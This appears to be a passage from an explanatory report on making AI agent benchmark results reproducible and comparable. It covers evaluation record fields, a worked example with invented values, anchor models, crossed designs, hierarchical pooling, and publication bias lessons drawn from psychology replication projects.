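The audit card that Ye and colleagues propose with their TRAILS taxonomy describes a claim rather than a run. Researchers state the claim, choose which parts of the simulation to vary, and say in advance which changes should matter and what result would preserve the claim. They then run the experiments and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. "GPT-5.2 is cooperative" would presumably count as sensitive to implementation, since it no longer holds when the persona is written as a list instead of a paragraph. Researchers fill in the card themselves, and the proposal includes no outside check. The card takes several experiments to complete, so it suits a paper better than a weekend project.

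*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing most of the configuration, which would shorten reports. Every model would run in the same harness, in an environment that evaluators can reset to a known version. Evaluators would label each score with the version number of the whole standard and compare scores only within the same version. They would report the agent's steps, the final state of the environment and the resources used, and sort failures into shared categories.

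Using the same interfaces and memory format is probably not enough to make scores from custom harnesses directly comparable, although Zhu and colleagues say it would be. Two such harnesses could still treat a cut-off reply differently, which appears to explain most of OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points in Liu and Han's tests. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues themselves note that when a model adds a stray comma to a tool request, a strict parser rejects the request while a lenient one repairs it.

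Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) give a shorter checklist in *ReproEvalCard*. They looked at 55 papers on systems built from several model calls and found that 75% lacked randomness controls and 61% lacked records of the intermediate steps.

Official guidance is less settled. The US standards agency NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, early in 2026 and invited comments until March 31 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary, and NIST collects no results under them. The first of the draft's three stages is to define the evaluation's objectives and choose benchmarks that meet them. In its comments, Princeton urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy.

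AI 800-2 appears to still be a draft. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, linked to the draft in July, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from late November, seeks comments on a different document. NAAIMES leaves agent tests out of its own guidance and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for advice on harnesses and test environments.

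### What is missing when several agents interact

Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that Every Eval Ever only partly supports tests with several agents. In the version under review in July 2026, an entry could still record only one model. According to EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a contributor asked about tests with several models and was told that support would come when the format became more modular, "instead of right now".

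If Ana's three agents were different models, she could submit three entries, but they would look like three separate tests. She could also describe the whole group under "additional details", but software that compares entries wouldn't know to look there. A usable record of her games needs a proper place for six things:

- The roster, with each agent's model, version, prompt and settings. In the GovSim fishery, how long a group with GPT-4o-mini lasted depended on its partners.
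- Turn order. An agent that speaks last can respond to everyone else's message, while agents that write at the same time can't.
- Who sees what. Every Eval Ever's optional transcript belongs to one model, so a private message between two other agents has no obvious place in it.
- The rule for invalid actions, with a count for each agent.
- Human interventions, like those in the AI Village's survey project, with their time and exact wording.
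- The number of independent games, including any that the evaluator excluded. Every Eval Ever has an optional field for the number of samples, but a sample could be a game, an agent or a single decision.

TRAILS mentions turn order and visibility only as things to vary in an experiment. Zhu and colleagues ask for reports of communication between agents but don't say what those reports should contain.

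### A completed record for Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each played ten games and filled in a record like this one. All the values are invented.

| Field | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Roster | Three copies of Model X, version 2026-02-10 | Same |
| Provider | The developer's own service | Same |
| Dates | March 3, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
| Harness | Own program, version 1.2, code public | Own program, version 0.4, code public |
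| Prompts | Full text attached, no persona | Same text |
| Rules | *MINDGAMES* three-player game, five rounds, length known to agents | Same |
| Turn order | All messages at once, then all choices at once | Same |
| Visibility | Agents see all messages, and all choices after each round | Same |
| Memory | Full history of the game | Same |
| Temperature | 1.0 | Same |
| Reply limit | 8,192 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
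| Unreadable choices | Left out of the rate | Recorded as defections |
| Human interventions | None | None |
| Independent games | 10, none excluded | 10, none excluded |
| Readable choices | 300 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Measure | Cooperative share of readable choices | Cooperative share of all choices |
| Result | 186 of 300, or 62% | 93 of 300, or 31% |
| Standard error, from game averages | 11 points | 11 points |
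| Logs | All replies, public | All replies, public |

Most of the configuration matches, which rules out many possible explanations. The important differences are the dates, the reply limit and the treatment of unreadable choices. The unreadable choices seem the best place to look first, because they made up half of Ben's total and his program counted all 150 of them as defections. His logs would show whether the model had run out of tokens. Of the 150 choices the program could read, 93 were cooperative, which is 62%, the same as Ana's rate.

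That match is partly luck. Ben's agents kept playing after they saw defections that no agent had chosen, and some of them may have retaliated. Correcting the arithmetic doesn't show how they would have behaved without those defections, so Ben needs to rerun his games with a higher limit. If the new rate is close to 62%, the limit was probably the cause. If it stays near 31% and the choices are now readable, a change in the service between March and June or an undocumented difference between the two programs becomes more plausible. With only ten games each, chance is also a possible explanation.

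Existing formats would capture only some of this. Community Evals would record the two percentages and perhaps the dates. Every Eval Ever has a field for the reply limit but none for the rule on unreadable choices.

Evaluation Cards has a signal for scores that differ by more than 5% of the scale, but its published formula for disagreement between evaluators would miss the difference between Ana's and Ben's results. The formula groups reports by whether they come from the developer, outsiders or a collaboration, and Ana and Ben are both outsiders. A second formula, which compares different setups within one group, could flag their results, but only if they had recorded the settings that differed.

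### A minimum record and a full one

Few volunteers will want to fill in nineteen rows. A field belongs in the minimum record if experiments show that it can greatly change a result, if nobody could rebuild the test without it, or if it takes only a few words to record.

| Field | Evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider or engine, and dates | Changing the engine moved one model's score by 16.6 points | Minimum |
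| Harness version and its limits | Changing the harness cost Devstral-2 28.6 points | Minimum |
| Full prompts | A persona's format changed cooperation by 76 points | Minimum |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 cost one model 11 to 15 points and barely affected another | Minimum |
| Invalid, failed and ungraded attempts | Ungraded conversations lowered one HAL harness's score by 13 points | Minimum |
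| Measure and number of independent runs | Unchanged coding agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points | Minimum |
| Roster, turn order and visibility | Partners mattered greatly in GovSim; the case for the other two is mainly that nobody can rebuild the game without them | Minimum for several agents |
| Human interventions | Single cases only, but "none" is one word | Minimum |
| Tokens and cost | Two harnesses tied at 45.1% on CocoaBench, for $111 and $166 | Full |
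| Seeds and hardware | Useful mainly for exact replay | Full |
| Published logs | Exposed several faults that scores alone had hidden | Full |

The evidence for recording logs is as strong as the evidence for most of the minimum record. The American and Singaporean institutes needed each other's transcripts to explain a gap of 6.5 points on a mathematics test. Batzner and colleagues reran some older published tests and found that the official zeros for the model Pythia on one reasoning benchmark came from empty replies. Their own run produced real answers and a low score above zero. Logs are in the full record rather than the minimum only because they are harder to publish than a line of settings, so a volunteer who can't publish them should still keep them.

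### Burden, secrecy and unused records

People won't fill in a form that takes longer to complete than the games took to run. Reuel and colleagues similarly note that documentation based on manual forms has rarely caught on. It works best if the harness writes the record automatically. Every Eval Ever has a converter for Inspect AI, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, that copies the model, prompt template, tools, limits and environment settings from the framework's log. Ana and Ben wrote their own programs, so no converter exists for those, but the programs already contain nearly everything in the table and could save it to a file at the start of each run. Ana and Ben would have to record human interventions by hand.

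Automatic records can be wrong. The converter for the lm-eval-harness framework enters zero when a reply has no numerical score, so a missing grade looks like a wrong answer. HAL's automatic logs counted some costs twice. It is worth comparing at least one automatic record with the raw output before trusting the rest.

Some evaluators keep their tasks private so that developers can't train models on them. They can still publish the configuration and the counts of failed attempts. Every Eval Ever accepts results on private tasks and can store a hash, a code computed from a task's text and its reference answer. If two evaluators' hashes match, they can be confident that they used the same task without showing it to anyone. The hash normally sits in a file beside the task, so they would have to publish it separately. Anyone who guessed a short task and its answer could then use the hash to confirm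 the guess. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks, like the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues found among 50 airline tasks. Evaluators can reduce that problem by letting an independent auditor read the tasks or by publishing old tasks when they replace them.

Personal data needs more caution. Ana's logs contain only text from models, but the AI Village's agents emailed strangers and surveyed people. Every Eval Ever's maintainers plan to mark faulty entries as retracted rather than delete them, so that earlier analyses remain reproducible. This is sensible for wrong scores, but it would leave someone's email address in a retracted entry. Contributors should therefore remove personal details before submitting anything, and note what they removed.

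Even a complete record may go unread. HAL's logs were already public when Liu found the faults in them. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party, which leaves little to compare. But where several organisations reported the same measure, 94 of 181 groups of scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Nobody knows in advance which results will conflict, and an evaluator who didn't save the reply limit may be unable to recover it a year later. This is a good reason to keep the compulsory part short and let the harness save the rest.

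## How separate experiments can be combined

Complete records show how two tests differ, but not how much each difference affects the scores. Suppose one volunteer tests model A on harness X and gets 60%, while another tests model B on harness Y and gets 66%. Both publish every prompt, setting and log. B may be the better model or Y the better harness, and no analysis of these two scores can determine how much of the 6-point gap comes from each.

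### An anchor model

An anchor is a model that every volunteer runs in addition to their own. Suppose the anchor scores 50% on X and 58% on Y. If harness effects are additive, meaning that a harness adds the same number of points to every model, then Y is worth 8 points more than X. A beats the anchor by 10 points and B beats it by 8, so A leads B by 2:

A − B = (60 − 50) − (66 − 58) = 2

The estimate depends on four scores instead of two, so chance affects it more. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as in the ten-run coding study, the standard error is 3 points, compared with 2.1 for a direct comparison on one harness. Reliably detecting a 2-point lead would take about 72 runs in total instead of 18. However, volunteers who use the same harness can share its anchor runs, so the number of runs each person needs to do falls as more people join.

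A model that passes or fails nearly every task makes a poor anchor, because differences between experiments barely change its score. An open-weight model is the safest choice because volunteers can archive it. For games, the frozen MindGames opponents link experiments in a similar way.

### When a harness suits some models better than others

The four scores can't show whether harness effects are additive. Suppose Y's only advantage is that it continues replies that hit the length limit, and only the anchor writes replies that long. A would then score 60% on both harnesses and B 66% on both, so B would lead by 6 points. Running A on Y would help settle this, because A should score 68% if harness effects are additive and 60% if Y helps only the anchor.

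The CORE-Bench Hard results show that an anchor can be badly misleading. Suppose the only scores available were 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 in CORE-Agent and 78% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 would appear to lead Sonnet 4 by 54 points with Opus 4.1 as the anchor, but by 27 with Sonnet 4.5 as the anchor. The actual lead was 9 points in CORE-Agent and 31 in Claude Code. These are single runs, but chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 9 and 54. Batzner and colleagues found the same interaction between model and scaffold in their pooled records. They also found that the cost difference, unlike the score difference, did not reverse, as Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both Opus models.

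*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) used a fully crossed experiment, with every model run in every harness, to measure how large such interactions usually are. Five open-weight models attempted 107 medical tasks in five harnesses, three times each, for 8,025 attempts in total. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%.

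The 12% for the interaction is probably too high. With three runs per combination, some of the variation between runs is counted as part of the interaction, and in a grid of this size chance alone would contribute about 6 percentage points. The rest is still enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

A factor that explains little of the overall variation can still have large effects on particular models. In Gringras's safety study, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes but changed one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points. Map-reduce also shifted sycophancy in opposite directions in Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, so neither model could serve as an anchor for the other on that test.

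### Dividing the runs among volunteers

Few volunteers can afford a full grid. In a partly crossed design, each model runs in several harnesses but not all of them. Suppose Ana and Ben recruit a third volunteer, Cleo, and divide three models, three harnesses and an anchor like this:

| Model | Harness X | Harness Y | Harness Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Ana and Ben | Ben and Cleo | Cleo and Ana |
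| A | Ana | Ben | |
| B | | Cleo | Ana |
| C | Ben | | Cleo |

Each volunteer tests four combinations. On each harness, two volunteers run the anchor. If their scores differ by more than chance would explain, that suggests a difference in their setups, such as the provider or an unrecorded setting. The 12 scores are used to estimate eight numbers: an overall average, three differences between models, two between harnesses and two between volunteers. This leaves four degrees of freedom for checking whether the effects are additive.

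*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) proves that if effects are additive, any two models joined by an unbroken chain of tested combinations can be compared, even if they were never tested in the same harness. A and B in the opening example have no such chain until the anchor connects X to Y.

It is best to assign combinations of model and harness at random. If people test Claude models mainly in Claude Code because they expect the two to work well together, some of the models' effect on the scores will be attributed to the harness, or the reverse.

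### The pooled model

A hierarchical model like the one in the government institutes' joint test can estimate these effects. For pass-or-fail tasks, a suitable version is

log-odds of success = average + task + model + harness + team + (model × harness) + (model × team) + (harness × team)

Modelling the log-odds of a probability *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. Each term after the average stands for a set of effects, such as one for each harness. The statistical model treats these effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. This pulls effects with little data towards zero, so one lucky run is less likely to put a harness at the top of the list.

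| Term | What the data must include |
|---|---|
| Task | Several models and harnesses attempting the same task |
| Model | The same model in several harnesses, with a chain connecting it to the others |
| Harness | The same harness with several models |
| Team | Two or more teams running the same model in the same harness |
| Model × harness | Several models that each run in two or more of the same harnesses, with repeated runs |
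| Model × team | Two or more teams running the same two models in the same harness |
| Harness × team | Two or more teams running the same model in the same two harnesses |
| Differences between runs | The same team repeating the same configuration |

Ana, Ben and Cleo can't estimate the last two interactions with this plan, because no two of them share more than one combination. They would have to leave those terms out, and any such effects would then distort the other estimates. They also need to repeat each run at least once, or they can't tell a model-harness interaction from chance. Three volunteers are far too few to estimate how much teams vary in general. In a game with several agents, they would have to keep the partners the same or add a term for them.

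The software will produce an estimate for every term, even when the data contain almost no information about it. Hardy and colleagues warn that the model's starting assumptions can stabilize a weak estimate but can't supply a missing comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that collecting more data from one design doesn't reduce some errors, such as those from the choice of scoring method. Evaluators can reduce these errors only by combining results from different designs.

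### Two attempts with real agent results

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from four public coding leaderboards. Whole agents rarely appear on more than one leaderboard, but models and harnesses often do, so the researchers estimated each agent's ability as the sum of a score for its model and a score for its harness. They then predicted results for combinations left out of the data. On SWE-bench Verified, a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time.

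That result is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. A baseline that used only how often other agents solved each task reached 85%, so most of the accuracy comes from information about which tasks are hard. Such a test could easily miss a model-harness interaction of several points. The team also cautions that additivity may fail as developers train more models for particular harnesses.

The pooled data gave better estimates of ability for models than for harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the developers had run every model in the same harness, Terminus 2, and model abilities estimated from the full data correlated at 0.97 with those estimated from these runs alone. But 46 of the 72 harnesses appeared only once in the four leaderboards, so Ge and colleagues could not estimate their abilities accurately. Those paired with a strong model tended to rank high. The analysis has no term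 for the team, so any advantage a company gains by carefully setting up its own harness counts toward the harness's estimated ability.

Hardy and colleagues fitted a richer statistical model, with interactions, to 29,923 attempts from HAL. The data cover 54 language models (counting each reasoning setting separately), 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. Nine of the language models appear on every benchmark and one harness appears on eight, and this overlap connects the results across benchmarks.

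Reliability is the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For fixed pairs of model and harness, estimated reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on each benchmark. For models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise these model-only estimates by no more than about 0.10, because extra tasks don't measure how a model would do in other harnesses. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

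The team checked its overall model estimates against four outside benchmarks. The estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with those benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for a plain average of HAL scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four checks used only six or seven models.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are much less certain, because six of the nine had only two harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between harnesses' rankings of the models was 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). HAL rarely repeated a configuration, so the analysis can't separate chance differences between runs from the most specific interactions. It also can't estimate precise effects for harnesses that appear on only one benchmark, and it has no team term because the data come from one project's leaderboard.

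An error in the data can also appear as an effect in a pooled model. HAL's archived τ-bench results still contain the ungraded conversations that Liu found. If the analysis used those files unchanged, it would have counted part of a grading error as an effect of the harness.

### What coordinated volunteers achieved in psychology

Psychologists have combined experiments from many teams on a much larger scale. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports the first Many Labs project, in which researchers tested 13 published effects on 36 samples with 6,344 participants. Ten effects replicated consistently. Effect sizes differed little between online and laboratory participants, or between participants in the United States and elsewhere. The team published its data with information about the participants and settings so that others could look for differences the team had missed.

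*Many Labs 2* tested 28 findings on 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved each protocol in advance. About half of the 125 samples received each protocol, so this design was also partly crossed. Fifteen findings replicated. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Effects again varied little from place to place, so a failed replication was hard to blame on one unusual laboratory.

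Volunteers who test agents could copy the shared protocols and the division of labour, but they can't expect results as stable, because changing the harness or prompt format can affect results far more than changing the country did in these projects. If every volunteer used the same harness and prompt, their pooled result would be very precise but would apply only to that harness and prompt.

A psychologist can also recruit new participants from much the same population ten years later, whereas companies retire models. Once a company retires the anchor model, volunteers can't connect new harnesses to old results unless they have already run the anchor and its successor in the same harness. Doing so adds two scores to the chain. In the opening example, the standard error would rise from 3.0 to 3.7 points, and the result would depend on additivity at one more step.

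### Results that nobody posts

Pooling also gives misleading results if people post only striking findings. Suppose 100 volunteers each compare an old harness with a new one that is exactly as good, and post only if the new one wins by at least 2 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, about 17 would post, and their average lead would be 3.1 points. In a meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, this false lead would have a margin of error of only about one point.

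Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*, looked at 15 effects in psychology that had been studied in both a meta-analysis and a multi-lab replication project. The meta-analyses gave estimates about three times as large as the multi-lab projects did, according to Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*.

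Lewis and colleagues doubt that selective publication explains the whole gap between the meta-analytic and multi-lab estimates. They reanalysed 13 of the meta-analyses after discarding every significant result in the expected direction. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but 62% of the estimates were still larger than their multi-lab counterparts. They assumed that publication depends only on whether a result is significant and in the expected direction, so the reanalysis may miss other kinds of selection. They suspect that small details of method also matter. When two of them repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first found an effect of 0.17, which rose to 0.71 after they removed minor differences from the original procedure.

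Researchers can also choose among many analyses of the same data. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) took 211 samples from preregistered multi-lab projects and calculated the results that other reasonable analyses would have produced, typically thousands per study. Only about 30% of studies had any significant result in the expected direction, but selecting those results could still have severely biased a meta-analysis.

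Preregistration makes selective reporting visible. For an agent test, the plan needs to specify the configurations, the number of runs, the grader and the treatment of failed attempts. If volunteers keep a public list of plans, anyone can count the planned tests whose results were never reported, which isn't possible with only a database of finished results.

The plan also has to describe the right experiment. Arjmandi committed an analysis plan for the harness comparison to the project's repository before any scored run, but the file named as the preregistration, in a separate private archive, described a comparison of four models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a registered effect appeared when a model graded the results, as planned, but disappeared when the researchers checked the submitted data against the correct answers. Registration kept them from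 quietly choosing the grader that gave better-looking results, but it didn't ensure that the planned grader was reliable.

Volunteers can post null results to databases such as Every Eval Ever and OpenEval, ideally with standard errors. A simple meta-analysis weights each result by 1 / (standard error)². Suppose Ana finds that a new harness adds 4 points, with a standard error of 2, and Ben finds no difference, with a standard error of 1. Ben's result gets four times the weight of Ana's, so the pooled estimate is 0.8 points, compared with 4 points if Ben had not posted his result.
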